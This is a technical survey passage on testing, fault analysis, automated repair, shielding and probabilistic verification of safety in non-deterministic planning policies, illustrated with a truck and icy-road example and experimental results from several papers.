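An unsafe run proves that a policy is unsafe, but it doesn't show that another policy would have been safe. Suppose the truck starts in a slide and the driver steers into the ditch. Braking could have ended in the ditch too, and the driver has no third option, so no policy was guaranteed to avoid the crash. If the truck starts at the depot and slides into the ditch from the hill road, the driver could have avoided the crash by taking the valley road.

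To distinguish these cases, we have to ask, for each state along the unsafe run, whether any policy starting there would have been safe. This is the safe-policy existence problem again.

### Bug states and faults

Recall that V<sup>π</sup>(*s*) is 1 if the policy π can reach an unsafe state from *s* and 0 otherwise, and that V\*(*s*) is the smallest value any policy achieves. The safe region consists of the states with V\*(*s*) = 0. Jain and colleagues use these values to define two further terms:

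- A state *s* is a bug state if V<sup>π</sup>(*s*) = 1 and V\*(*s*) = 0, so that π is unsafe from *s* but some other policy is safe.
- A decision (*s*, π(*s*)) is a fault if *s* is in the safe region and T(*s*, π(*s*)) contains a state outside it.

To compute V\*, we start with the same values as for V<sup>π</sup> and repeat the following update, called a backup, until nothing changes:

V(*s*) ← min<sub>*a* ∈ A(*s*)</sub> max<sub>*s′* ∈ T(*s*, *a*)</sub> V(*s′*)

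In the road example, only the ditch starts with the value 1. Steering and braking can both end there, so the slide's value rises to 1. Taking the hill can now lead to a state with value 1, but taking the valley can't, so the junction stays at 0. No other values change, so the safe region consists of the depot, the junction, the valley road and the town.

The values for the states that the hill policy can enter are as follows:

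| State | V<sup>π</sup> for the hill policy | V\* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 1 | 0 | bug state |
| Junction | 1 | 0 | bug state, and taking the hill is a fault |
| Slide | 1 | 1 | outside the safe region |
| Ditch | 1 | 1 | unsafe |
| Town | 0 | 0 | goal |

The depot is a bug state even though driving away from it is harmless. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a car accelerates towards a wall, and every earlier state of the run is also a bug state, including the one where it turned a corner 27 steps earlier. A bug state is therefore one after which something goes wrong, and a fault is the decision responsible. The hill policy's only fault is taking the hill at the junction, and choosing the valley there instead makes the policy safe.

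The starting values matter because loops can give the equation several solutions. In the road example, the equation also holds if every state except the town has the value 1. The valley road would then have the value 1 only because driving on may leave the truck there, where the value is already 1. Jain and colleagues show that starting from 0 always leads to the smallest solution, which is the correct one.

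Every unsafe run that starts in the safe region contains a fault, because the run ends outside the region and the decision at the step where it leaves is a fault. A run can contain several faults. Suppose the route has two icy hills, each with a valley road beside it, and the truck crosses the first hill but slides off the second. Both decisions to take the hill are faults, although the first turned out well.

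Cascioli and colleagues count a decision as a fault only if it occurs in one of the policy's runs. Without this condition, the policy that waits at the depot but would take the hill at the junction would have a fault despite being safe. Under their definition, a safe policy has no faults, and an unsafe policy has at least one if every starting state is in the safe region. If the truck may start in a slide, a policy can be unsafe without having any faults.

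A fault gives up a guarantee of safety, which isn't always a bad decision. Cascioli and colleagues give the example of crossing a road despite the risk of being hit by a meteorite. Similarly, if the valley road were closed, every action at the junction could lead to a slide, so the junction would be outside the safe region. Driving away from the depot would then be a fault, but also the only way to reach the town. In 12 of the 13 benchmark domains that Cascioli and colleagues use, a safe policy exists from every starting state, but it doesn't necessarily reach the goal.

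### Working backwards from the unsafe states

The most direct algorithm solves the two-player game against the environment. A player's attractor of a target set is the set of states from which that player can force a visit to the target. *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) constructs an attractor by repeatedly adding the states from which the player can force a visit to the current set in one step. The states outside the safe region are the environment's attractor of the unsafe states.

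Schmalz and Jain adapt this construction to non-deterministic planning:

1. Put all the unsafe states on a list.
2. Take a state off the list. Mark every decision, meaning every pair of a state and an action, that can lead to it.
3. If all the actions of some state now have marks, add that state to the list, unless it has been there before.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty. The states that were never on the list form the safe region.

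In the road example, the algorithm marks steering and braking because of the ditch. The slide has no other actions, so the algorithm adds it to the list and then marks taking the hill. The junction still has an unmarked action, taking the valley, so the algorithm stops.

The program can avoid repeatedly rechecking all of a state's actions by keeping a counter of how many are still unmarked. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) uses such counters and creates one only when a state first gains a successor in the attractor. The work then depends on the number of transitions into the attractor. In the worst case this is every transition in the graph, at most *bm* for *m* decisions with up to *b* outcomes each.

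No other algorithm in Schmalz and Jain's comparison has a better worst case, but only this one ran out of memory while listing the unsafe states. In the truck model with 100 fuel levels and ten packages, "the truck is in the ditch" is true in about 28 billion states. At 40 bits per state, the list would take about 140 gigabytes, and the memory limit in the experiments was 12 gigabytes.

Schmalz and Jain also tried storing sets of states as binary decision diagrams. The diagram of the unsafe states was small, but after a few backward steps the diagrams became too large for memory. Schubert and Höller had more success with such diagrams when they searched forwards under a fixed policy. A backward search has to consider every action and includes many states that no trip could produce.

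### Searching for a safe policy with TarjanSafe

To find out whether one particular state is in the safe region, it's enough to find one safe policy from it. Jain and colleagues developed TarjanSafe, a depth-first search that tries to construct such a policy. For a given state, it does the following:

1. Answer "no" if the state is unsafe or the search has already recorded it as outside the safe region. Answer "yes" if it is a goal or the search has recorded it as safe.
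2. Otherwise, try the actions in turn. An action works if each of its outcomes either is already on the current search path or gets a "yes" from this same procedure.
3. If no action works, record the state as outside the safe region and answer "no".
4. If an action works, answer "yes", but record the state as safe only if the answer doesn't depend on an earlier state on the path.

An outcome already on the current path is acceptable because it closes a loop, and an agent can stay forever in a loop that has no unsafe states. But this answer is provisional while the search is working on the earlier state. The algorithm determines when a provisional answer becomes final using Robert Tarjan's 1972 method for finding groups of states that can all reach one another. It is named after that method.

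Suppose the search starts at the junction and tries the hill first. The town is a goal, so that outcome is acceptable. In the slide, steering fails because of the ditch. Braking may lead back to the junction, which is on the current path, but it may also end in the ditch, so it fails too. The search records the slide as outside the safe region and tries the valley. On the valley road, driving on leads to the town or back to the same road, so the search returns "yes".

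In the best case, TarjanSafe tries the right action first in every state it visits, so it visits only the states in the smallest safe policy graph. At the depot, if it tries waiting first, it visits only one state. It can therefore be much faster than backward propagation, which would still have to list 28 billion ditch states in the larger model.

In the worst case, TarjanSafe takes exponential time even when nothing is unsafe. Schmalz and Jain prove this with a layered graph, which we can picture as a circular truck route. The route has *d* stages, and at each one traffic puts the truck in the left or right lane. After the last stage, the truck passes through a final state and returns to the start. There are 2*d* + 2 states with one action each, but 2<sup>*d*</sup> paths from the start to the final state.

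Every state on this route leads back to the start, so the search can't finalize any answer until it has finished with the start. When it reaches a stage by a new combination of lanes, it can't reuse its earlier answer and explores the rest of the route again. With 30 stages there are only 62 states but more than a billion paths. Backward propagation would finish immediately because there are no unsafe states to list.

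Schmalz and Jain give the lower bound as 2<sup>*m*</sup>. In their example *m* = 2*d* + 2, so the number of paths, 2<sup>*d*</sup>, equals 2<sup>*m*/2 − 1</sup>, which is smaller but still exponential in *m*.

### Improved policy iteration

Policy iteration, a standard method for Markov decision processes, starts with some policy and repeatedly corrects it. Schmalz and Jain's version, called iPI, avoids TarjanSafe's repeated work by accepting provisional answers and checking them in a later pass. It works as follows:

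1. Mark the unsafe states and choose an order in which to try the actions of each state.
2. Search from the state in question, visiting each state at most once. In each state, choose the first action that doesn't lead to a marked state. If the search has already visited an outcome during this pass and not marked it, assume that it is safe.
3. If every action in a state can lead to a marked state, mark that state too.
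4. If the starting state now has a mark, no safe policy exists from it. If the pass added no marks, the chosen actions form a safe policy. Otherwise, keep the marks and repeat from step 2.

The algorithm starts from the depot, with driving and the hill first in the order. In the first pass, it marks the slide and switches to the valley. In the second pass, it chooses the valley again and adds no marks, so it has found a safe policy. This policy differs from the hill policy only at the junction.

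The paper's pseudocode stops only after a pass that encounters no marked state. On the road example it would never stop, because every pass tries the hill first and encounters the slide. The steps above therefore stop when a pass adds no marks.

Schmalz and Jain give a small example in which one pass isn't enough. In terms of the truck, suppose a sliding truck has only one action, which leads to either a grass verge or the ditch. From the verge, the only action leads back into the slide. At the junction, the truck can take the hill, which always causes a slide, or a track that leads to the verge.

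The first pass goes from the junction to the slide and then to the verge. The verge leads back to the slide, which has been visited but not yet marked, so the pass treats the verge as safe. It then finds the ditch and marks the slide. Back at the junction, it tries the track and accepts it because the verge is unmarked. Only the second pass finds that the verge leads to a marked state. It marks the verge and then the junction, so the correct answer is that no safe policy exists.

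Each pass before the last marks at least one new state, so with *n* states there are at most *n* passes. Each pass takes at most about *bm* steps. On the circular route with 30 stages, iPI needs only one pass over 62 states.

| Algorithm | Best case if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Backward propagation | number of unsafe states | *bm* |
| TarjanSafe | number of states in the smallest safe policy graph | exponential in *m* |
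| iPI | number of states in the smallest safe policy graph | *bmn* |

If no safe policy exists, all three can sometimes stop after one or two steps.

### How fast the algorithms are in practice

Jain and colleagues took up to 1,000 states per problem from the unsafe runs their fuzzer had found and checked whether each state was in the safe region. They compared TarjanSafe with value iteration, which applies backups to the whole graph, and with LAO\* and LRTDP, two methods for Markov decision processes that apply backups only to the states they visit. Each check could use up to 30 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory.

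Value iteration almost always ran out of memory while building the graph. The other methods decided almost all states in a fraction of a second, and TarjanSafe was the fastest overall. It often found a loop that kept the agent safe, like the truck waiting at the depot. LRTDP did slightly better on the hardest states outside the safe region.

Jain and colleagues find the faults in an unsafe run by working backwards from its end, keeping all earlier results. For the run depot, junction, slide, ditch, they would first establish that no policy is safe from the slide, and then that some policy is safe from the junction. These results show that taking the hill is a fault.

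TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86 percent of the unsafe runs, and almost always exactly one. The other runs either contain no fault or contain one the search could not confirm within its limits. Since most of the benchmarks have a safe policy from every starting state, the limits probably explain many of these cases. Confirming a fault is harder than confirming a bug state, because it also requires proving that no policy is safe from one of the outcomes.

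Schmalz and Jain compared TarjanSafe with iPI on larger versions of most of these problems, with a limit of 15 minutes per state. The two algorithms performed about equally well, and iPI decided almost all states within a second. Schmalz and Jain also tried three orders for the actions: the model's order, the learned policy's order of preference, and a random order. All three led to safe policies quickly, but the model's order was the fastest because it required no sorting or shuffling.

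The difference between the algorithms appeared in a new domain based on the game Flappy Bird. A bird moves up or down at each step through a field of fixed obstacles, and each move may or may not also carry it to the right. When it reaches the right side, it starts again on the left, so a safe policy keeps it flying forever. As on the circular route, many paths lead to the same positions, and all these positions belong to one large loop.

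iPI scaled exponentially better than TarjanSafe on states in the safe region of this domain, but there was no significant difference on states outside it, because a search can show that the starting state has no safe policy without exploring every path. Schmalz and Jain designed the domain to be difficult for TarjanSafe, so it doesn't show how often such problems occur in practice. But iPI adds almost no overhead on the other benchmarks, and it removes the risk of a running time exponential in the number of states.

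### Limiting how often the alternative may differ

A safe policy that differs greatly from the original may not help much in correcting it. Jain and colleagues therefore also ask whether there is a safe policy that differs from π at most *r* times in any run, and they call a state *r*-safe if it has such a policy. If a bug state is 1-safe, changing one decision per run is enough to avoid the failure, although different runs may need different changes.

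They compute this by giving each deviation a cost of 1 and each unsafe state a cost of *r* + 1:

- J(*s*) = *r* + 1 if *s* is unsafe,
- J(*s*) = 0 if *s* is a goal state, and
- J(*s*) = min<sub>*a* ∈ A(*s*)</sub> ([*a* ≠ π(*s*)] + max<sub>*s′* ∈ T(*s*, *a*)</sub> J(*s′*)) in every other case.

The square brackets equal 1 if the action differs from the policy's choice and 0 otherwise. A state is *r*-safe exactly when J(*s*) ≤ *r*, where J is again the smallest solution.

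Under the hill policy with *r* = 1, completed with "drive" on the valley road, the ditch has value 2. A slide also has value 2, because steering may end in the ditch. The valley road has value 0. At the junction, taking the hill has value 2 and taking the valley has value 1, because it deviates from the policy once. The depot also has value 1, so it is 1-safe.

In the experiments, limiting the deviations did not speed up proofs that a state is safe and often made them considerably slower, even though it leaves fewer policies to consider. This is because a deviation can't be part of a loop, since the agent would repeat it without end. The waiting policy differs from the hill policy every time it waits, so no finite *r* allows it. An unlimited search can prove the depot safe after one step by waiting, while a search with *r* = 1 has to follow the valley road all the way to the town.

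For the same reason, some bug states are not *r*-safe for any *r*. If the valley road were closed, waiting forever would be the only safe policy at the depot. In the experiments, the limited searches found far fewer bug states than the unlimited search.

The limit did help with negative answers. Showing that a state is not 1-safe almost always took much less computation than showing that no policy is safe from it, because the search had fewer alternatives to rule out. But the result is weaker, because a policy with more deviations might still be safe. Jain and colleagues suggest using the limited version to look for faults when the unlimited search takes too long.

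### Test oracles and better alternatives

Researchers first developed this approach for plan cost. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022) object that earlier testing methods counted every failure against the policy, even unavoidable ones. They define a bug as a state from which another policy would do better by a chosen measure. In their classical planning experiments, a state counted as a bug if the policy, starting there, reached the goal at a higher cost than necessary or failed to reach it when it was reachable.

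Finding the lowest possible cost is often infeasible, so Steinmetz and colleagues use test oracles, which confirm some bugs but not all. They show that lower bounds on cost don't help to confirm a bug, although planning research offers many methods for calculating them. If a policy's plan costs 12 and every plan is known to cost at least 7, the policy may still be optimal. Only an alternative that costs less than 12 proves that it isn't. In safety testing, a better policy likewise confirms a bug state, but confirming a fault also requires a lower bound, namely a proof that V\* is 1 for one of the outcomes.

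Steinmetz and colleagues left open how to find the decisions responsible for a bug. They illustrated the difficulty with two states, each with one action that leads to the goal and one that leads to the other state. If moving between the states is free, each move is compatible with some optimal policy. But a policy that moves to the other state from both never reaches the goal. This problem doesn't arise with safety, because looping forever within the safe region is allowed. Any combination of decisions that stay in the safe region forms a safe policy, so we can judge each decision separately.

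Steinmetz and colleagues report that testing for cost was also much slower, taking hours to produce useful results, compared with fractions of a second per state for safety. Part of the difference comes from their policies, which took at least 0.2 seconds to choose each action and often needed hundreds of actions per run. Staying safe is also an easier task than reaching a goal at low cost.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a concept similar to a fault. It runs a depth-first search for a run that completes the task, backtracking whenever the search reaches an unsafe state. It calls a state on the successful run a boundary state if the search had earlier taken a wrong turn from it. In the road example, a search that tried the hill, ended in the ditch and then took the valley would identify the junction as a boundary state. Unlike a fault, which is a bad decision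 the policy actually makes, a boundary state only shows where a bad decision is possible.

Later test oracles use less computation to look for better alternatives. Metamorphic oracles compare related states. If a policy delivers its packages when it starts with half a tank of fuel but fails when it starts from the same place with a full tank, the failure was avoidable. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) describes an oracle that stores the lowest known cost for each state and uses it to improve the estimates for related states.

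*Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) takes alternative policies from the training of the tested policy, which produces many intermediate policies. If an alternative does better than the tested policy from some state, that state is a bug. The method can also combine policies, for example by following the original to some point and an alternative from there. The paper kept 20 alternatives and tried up to five on each state.

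The policy failed to reach the goal from some states. The table shows the percentage of these states that each method confirmed as bugs. Some of them may have no solution, so 100 percent is not always possible.

| Domain | Best earlier oracle | Policy comparison | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 48.1 | 35.4 | 75.0 |
| Satellite observations | 96.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Painting floor tiles | 2.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
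| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 73.2 | 6.1 | 73.2 |

The methods often find different bugs, so combining them works best. Policy comparison did poorly on Sokoban, probably because the alternative policies fail in the same places as the policy under test. That policy solved 7 of the 43 problems, and running it together with the nine best alternatives solved only one more.

Sievers and colleagues work in classical planning, so they can run an alternative once and compare the costs. In a non-deterministic problem, a tester would have to verify the alternative from that state before using it as evidence that the original policy's failure was avoidable.

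## Repairing an unsafe policy

If a policy is a table, changing one entry can repair it. In the hill policy, changing "hill" to "valley" at the junction is enough. A learned policy computes its decisions from weights or leaf values that many states share, so changing the decision at the junction may also change decisions in other states.

Cascioli and colleagues built a debugging loop for tree-ensemble policies. It combines fuzzing, fault analysis and verification with a new repair step. Jörg Hoffmann, one of the loop's developers, described it as fully automatic in a keynote at PRL 2026, a workshop on planning and reinforcement learning, though a person still has to supply the model and the unsafety condition.

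### The debugging loop

The loop keeps a list of faults, which are decisions that can take the agent out of the safe region. It works as follows:

1. Fuzz the current policy to find unsafe runs.
2. Look for faults on these runs and add them to the list.
3. If the list has grown, change the policy so that it takes a different action at every fault on the list, and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, run a verifier. If the policy is safe, stop. If the verifier finds an unsafe run, return to step 2 with that run.

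The replacement action may also be unsafe. Suppose the junction had a third road that was also icy. The repair might move the truck from the hill to this road, and the next round would find the new fault. Because the hill would still be on the list, the policy couldn't switch back to it, so only the valley would be left.

Earlier repair methods for machine-learning models dealt with single decisions, so the tester knew which output was wrong. An unsafe run of a policy may contain many harmless decisions before the bad one, so the repair loop first needs fault analysis to find which decision to repair.

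### Choosing new leaf values

Suppose the truck's state includes the amount of ice on the hill and the number of packages on board, both from 0 to 10. The hill is slippery only when the ice is at least 5. At the junction, the policy adds up scores from two trees:

| Leaf | Hill | Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1: ice below 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Tree 1: ice 5 or more | 2 | 3 |
| Tree 2: fewer than 3 packages | 4 | 1 |
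| Tree 2: 3 packages or more | 3 | 1 |

This policy always takes the hill. When the hill is slippery, taking it outscores the alternative 6 to 4 with a light load and 5 to 4 with a heavy one. Suppose fuzzing finds a crash with ice at 7 and one package on board. We then add taking the hill in that state to the list.

To repair the fault, we have to make the valley outscore the hill in that state, say by at least 1. The hill currently leads by 2, so the leaf values have to change by 3 in total. One solution is to lower the hill's score in the "ice 5 or more" leaf from 2 to −1. The valley then outscores the hill by 4 to 3 with a light load and by 4 to 2 with a heavy one. The repaired policy avoids the hill in all 66 combinations of ice and load in which the hill is slippery, although fuzzing found only one of them.

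Another solution also changes the values by a total of 3, lowering the hill's score in the light-load leaf from 4 to 1. This fixes the listed fault, but a heavily loaded truck still takes the slippery hill, and a later round has to find that fault. If both faults are listed from the start, a total change of 3 is still enough, and every solution has to fix both.

In general, let ν<sub>*l*,*a*</sub> be the old score of action *a* in leaf *l*, and ν′<sub>*l*,*a*</sub> the new one. The repair minimises the sum of all the changes |ν′<sub>*l*,*a*</sub> − ν<sub>*l*,*a*</sub>|, subject to one constraint for each fault (*s*, *a*):

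Σ<sub>*l*</sub> ν′<sub>*l*,*a*</sub> < max<sub>*a′* ≠ *a*</sub> Σ<sub>*l*</sub> ν′<sub>*l*,*a′*</sub>

Here *l* ranges over the leaves that *s* reaches, one per tree, and *a′* over the other applicable actions. The maximum means that at least one other action has to beat *a*. Cascioli and colleagues express this as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each alternative action gets a variable that is 1 if that action has to beat *a*, and at least one of these variables must be 1.

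The repair problem stays fairly small because only leaves reached by some fault are relevant. The policies in the experiments had 20 trees of depth at most 5, and so up to 640 leaves, but a single fault involves only 20 of them. In a neural network, by contrast, any weight may influence the decision.

### Adding a tree when no values work

Suppose instead that the hill becomes slippery only when the ice reaches 6, and that meltwater makes the valley road unsafe when the ice is below 6. The first repair above then causes a new fault, because it sends a truck with one package through the valley when the ice is at 5. This state reaches the same leaves as the one with ice at 7, so both get the same scores, and no leaf values can make the policy choose the hill at 5 and the valley at 7.

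When the solver reports such a conflict, it also returns a set of contradictory constraints in which removing any one resolves the contradiction. The loop then trains a small tree that puts the states involved into different leaves, here by testing whether the ice is below 6. The new tree's scores start at 0, so adding it doesn't change any decision. The solver runs again and can now raise the hill's score by 2 in the "below 6" leaf. With one package and ice at 5, the hill now has the higher score, 5 to 4, and the decision with ice at 7 stays the same.

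The same contradiction can't occur again after that. Since there are only finitely many sets of constraints, the solver eventually finds suitable values.

### Penalty trees

A simpler repair adds one penalty tree per fault. The tree checks every state variable and lowers the faulty action's score in exactly one state. In the first version of the example, all total scores lie between 2 and 8, so a penalty of 7 is always enough. With ice at 7 and one package, the hill's score falls from 6 to −1, and the truck takes the valley.

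Nothing changes in the other 65 combinations with a slippery hill. Fixing all 66 would take 66 penalty trees, and fuzzing would first have to find every fault.

### When the loop ends with a safe policy

Cascioli and colleagues prove that the loop ends with a safe policy if there are finitely many states, a safe policy exists from every starting state, and time and memory are unlimited. They also assume that the fuzzer can generate every run, that fault analysis finds every fault on a run, and that the verifier always gives a correct answer.

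Every unsafe run starts in the safe region and therefore contains a fault. This fault is new, because the current policy avoids every listed fault. Each failed verification therefore adds at least one decision to the list, and there are only finitely many decisions. The list also never rules out every action in a state, because each state in the safe region has at least one action that is certain to stay there, and such an action is never a fault.

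If some starting state is outside the safe region, the loop can repeat forever. Suppose the truck may start in a slide and the policy steers. The verifier returns the run "slide, steer, ditch", but this run contains no fault because the truck was never in the safe region. The repair step therefore has nothing to change, and the verifier may return the same run again. Cascioli and colleagues stop the loop when this happens. They also tried going back to fuzzing but found no new unsafe runs.

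Even without the verifier, repeated fuzzing and repair would eventually remove every fault, whether or not a safe policy exists. But when no safe policy exists, the verifier reports every policy as unsafe, so it can't be used to confirm that the faults are gone and repair can stop. Cascioli and colleagues leave open how to prove the absence of faults in this case.

### How much safer the policies became

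The experiments covered 47 problem instances from 13 domains. The loop debugged each policy using 10,000 random starting states, and Cascioli and colleagues then evaluated it on 10,000 others. If a problem had few starting states, they used all of them for both debugging and evaluation. They counted a starting state as unsafe if the policy could reach an unsafe state from it. Where they couldn't check every reachable state, they sampled 100 runs.

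The table shows eight of the instances. The numbers in brackets are size parameters, and all other numbers are percentages.

| Problem | Unsafe starts before | After leaf-value repair | With penalty trees | Runs reaching goal before | After leaf-value repair | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight blocks, cost-ignoring | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 77.7 | yes |
| Eight blocks, cost-aware | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 91.8 | 37.3 | no answer |
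| Airbus logistics (5) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 69.4 | 100.0 | yes |
| Truck, one-way line (30, 20) | 100.0 | 1.2 | 95.3 | 0.0 | 98.8 | no answer |
| Truck, one-way line, icy, with parking (30, 20) | 99.9 | 21.1 | 99.7 | 46.2 | 46.2 | no answer |
| Truck, two-way line (30, 20) | 80.9 | 0.3 | 80.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | no answer |
| Truck, two-way line, icy (15, 10) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.2 | 17.2 | 13.8 | yes |
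| Following another car | 22.4 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 100.0 | no answer |

Verification proved the repaired policy safe in six of the 21 instances in the paper's main results. In the full set of 47, it proved nine safe and ran out of time or memory on 27. The loop ended earlier on the other 11, mostly because fault analysis ran out of memory.

A result of 0.0 percent does not prove that the policy is safe. Finding 10,000 sampled starting states safe shows only, at 95 percent confidence, that the policy is unsafe from fewer than about 0.03 percent of all starting states, which could still be many states in a large model.

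Leaf-value repair usually fixed far more than the faults on its list. On the larger two-way line, where the list had 14,185 faults, changing leaf values cut the share of unsafe starts from 80.9 to 0.3 percent without adding a tree. Adding 14,185 penalty trees made no measurable difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to penalty trees because the faults came from debugging the leaf-repaired policies. A policy with penalty trees may have other faults, and it never went through its own debugging loop.

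Only the Airbus problem needed additional trees. It was also the only problem in the main results on which the repair step took long. The solver took 45 hours on the instance in the table and at most a few seconds on the other problems.

Verification was by far the slowest step on most problems, and leaving it out usually made no difference to the measured safety. On the icy two-way line, however, the loop without verification stopped with 29.3 percent of the starting states still unsafe. In the full loop, the verifier found an unsafe run that fuzzing had missed, and further repairs led to a policy that it proved safe. On the next larger instance, the loop without verification left 45.9 percent of starting states unsafe, while the full loop again ended with a proof of safety.

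### Does the repaired policy still reach the goal?

Cascioli and colleagues conclude that repair made the policies safer without making them reach the goal less often, except in block-stacking. In many cases the policy reached the goal more often, because a run that ends in a crash can't reach it. On the larger one-way line, the share of successful runs rose from 0 to 98.8 percent. Some other policies, such as the one for the larger two-way line, never reached the goal before or after the repair, so the repair couldn't have lowered their success rate.

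Their conclusion omits a smaller exception, the icy two-way line. There, goal-reaching fell from 17.2 to 13.8 percent in the policy that the verifier proved safe. The loop without verification raised it to 20.4 percent but left 29.3 percent of starts unsafe.

In block-stacking, the repairs made the policy loop, moving blocks safely without ever finishing. Repairing the cost-aware policy's 15 listed faults lowered goal-reaching from 91.8 to 37.3 percent. The cost-ignoring policy had one fault, and repairing it lowered goal-reaching from 92.0 to 77.7 percent. A single penalty tree for that same fault also removed all the unsafe starts, and goal-reaching rose slightly to 92.8 percent.

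The smallest change in leaf values can alter a policy's behaviour more than a larger change would. If many states share a leaf and their two best actions have nearly equal scores, a small change to that leaf can reverse many decisions that were fine. When a policy has only a few faults, it seems worth trying penalty trees as well.

### Retraining

Another option is to retrain the policy with a penalty for the faulty decisions. Cascioli and colleagues reject this because retraining doesn't guarantee a different action at any particular fault and may change much more of the policy than necessary.

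Retraining works for neural networks and doesn't need a model of the environment. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* describes a method of this kind. When testing reveals unsafe behaviour, a fuzzer searches for demonstrations of safe behaviour, and the agent learns from them. The method only needs to run the environment and observe the results. The resulting policies performed well and behaved safely in tests, although the training used no expert demonstrations.

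A retrained policy and a policy with new leaf values both need verifying from scratch, although with new leaf values we know that the listed faults are gone.

### Shielding

A shield leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its decisions while the agent is acting. Before each action, the shield checks whether any outcome could leave the safe region, and if so, it chooses another action. If *R* is the safe region, the permitted actions in a state *s* are

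permitted(*s*) = {*a* ∈ A(*s*) : T(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *R*}.

The shielded policy takes the permitted action with the highest score. This works like applicability filtering, but with a stricter condition. At the junction, taking the hill may lead to a slide, so only the valley is permitted. At the depot, driving and waiting are both permitted.

Every state in *R* has at least one permitted action, and permitted actions never lead out of *R*. *R* is therefore an inductive invariant. The shielded policy is safe from every starting state in *R*, however many faults the original policy has, so there is no need to find those faults or verify the original policy.

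The shield needs a model of the environment, the exact current state, and a way to tell whether a state is in *R*. Computing all of *R* in advance is infeasible for many of the models discussed here, but a shield could check only the possible next states with iPI. This took less than a second for almost every state in the 2026 experiments of Schmalz and Jain. They didn't run a shield, but these times give an idea of how long a shield's checks would take. Checking the hill takes up to two calls because it has two outcomes, and if the hill fails, the shield also has to check the valley. That is fast enough for a truck driver at a junction but too slow for a controller that has to act every hundredth of a second.

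The shield also needs a fallback for when a check takes too long. It could store the safe policy that iPI found in the last successful check and follow that. The stored policy may be quite similar to the learned one, because iPI can start from the learned policy and change it only where it finds danger.

Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated shielding mainly in small, discrete domains. Repair happens mostly before the agent is in use. A policy with new leaf values and no extra trees runs as fast as before, without needing the model. But unless verification succeeds, the repaired policy may still have undiscovered faults, which a shield would catch. A shield could therefore be useful for the 27 repaired policies for which verification produced no result, if its checks are fast enough.

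A shield can also keep the agent from reaching its goal. Suppose the truck could wait at the junction, and the policy ranked waiting second, after the hill. The shield would block the hill, so the truck would wait. Waiting would leave the state unchanged, so the same thing would happen at every step. The truck would be safe but would never arrive, much like the repaired block-stacking policies.

### When the goal requires risk

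Some goals can't be reached without risk, which is an objection to removing every fault. Cascioli and colleagues accept this in general, but they are addressing a user who wants the best policy among the safe ones. For that user, every fault is a mistake, however rarely it leads to a crash, because the best safe policy would act differently in that state. Training with rewards and penalties only approximates this aim, and the loop corrects the result.

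A user may want safety wherever it is possible, even if no policy is safe from the start. For example, a driver on an icy road should still stop at red lights, even though nobody can guarantee safe driving there. Similarly, a truck that starts in a slide may get back to the junction by braking. It can stay safe from there, so taking the hill is still a fault.

The reply is less convincing when safe policies exist but none reaches the goal. With the valley road closed, driving away from the depot is a fault, so a successful repair would stop all deliveries. A driver who accepts the 5 percent crash risk calculated earlier would prefer the unrepaired hill policy.

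For such cases, Cascioli and colleagues suggest setting an upper limit on the probability of failure. A fault would then be a decision after which the agent can no longer stay within the limit. Driving to the junction would be acceptable with a limit of 10 percent but would still be a fault with a limit of 1 percent. The repair methods would still work, since they only need a list of decisions to avoid, but extending fault analysis and verification to such limits is an open problem.

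## Probabilities, hidden information and wrong models

Verification also changes when the requirement is a limit on the probability of failure. The verifiers described so far use models that list an action's possible outcomes but not their probabilities, so they can only determine whether a policy can fail. If the model includes probabilities, a verifier can calculate the policy's probability of failure.

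### How likely is a crash?

Once a policy fixes the action in every state of a Markov decision process, only chance remains, and the result is called a Markov chain. The probability *p*(*s*) of ever reaching an unsafe state from *s* follows almost the same rules as V<sup>π</sup>(*s*), with an average in place of the maximum:

- *p*(*s*) = 1 if *s* is unsafe,
- *p*(*s*) = 0 if *s* is a goal state, and
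- *p*(*s*) = Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> P(*s′* | *s*, π(*s*)) *p*(*s′*) in every other case.

P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. The smallest solution is again the correct one. Suppose, as before, that one hill crossing in ten causes a slide and steering fails half the time. Under the hill policy, the slide has the value 0.5 and the junction has the value 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the policy brakes instead of steering, the truck may return to the junction and try the hill again, so *p*(junction) = 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × *p*(junction)), which gives about 0.053.

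The hill policy's failure probability is therefore within a limit of 0.1 but above a limit of 0.01. Worst-case verification rejects the policy under both limits, because it considers only which next states have positive probability. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the conversion to a model without probabilities as removing impossible transitions and dropping the probabilities from the rest. In a finite model, an unsafe run exists exactly when the failure probability is above 0, so worst-case verification is equivalent to setting the limit to 0.

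One argument for a higher limit is that there may be no useful policy that meets a limit of 0, as when the valley road is closed. Another is that worst-case verification treats small and large risks alike. If a rockfall pushes the truck off the valley road on one trip in a million, worst-case verification rejects both the valley policy and the hill policy, although the hill policy crashes 50,000 times as often.

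A worst-case proof remains valid when the probabilities are wrong or unknown. A per-trip limit on crash probability can also hide how much risk builds up over many trips. A policy that only just meets a limit of 0.01 has a 63 percent chance of at least one crash in 100 trips.

A model can combine the two standards by using probabilities only where they are known. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026), an action can have several operators, each with its own probabilities. The environment determines which operator applies, and the outcome then follows that operator's probabilities. Suppose taking the hill causes a slide with probability 0.02 on snow and 0.1 on ice, and nobody knows how often the road is icy. The verifier assumes ice, so the hill policy's failure probability is 0.05.

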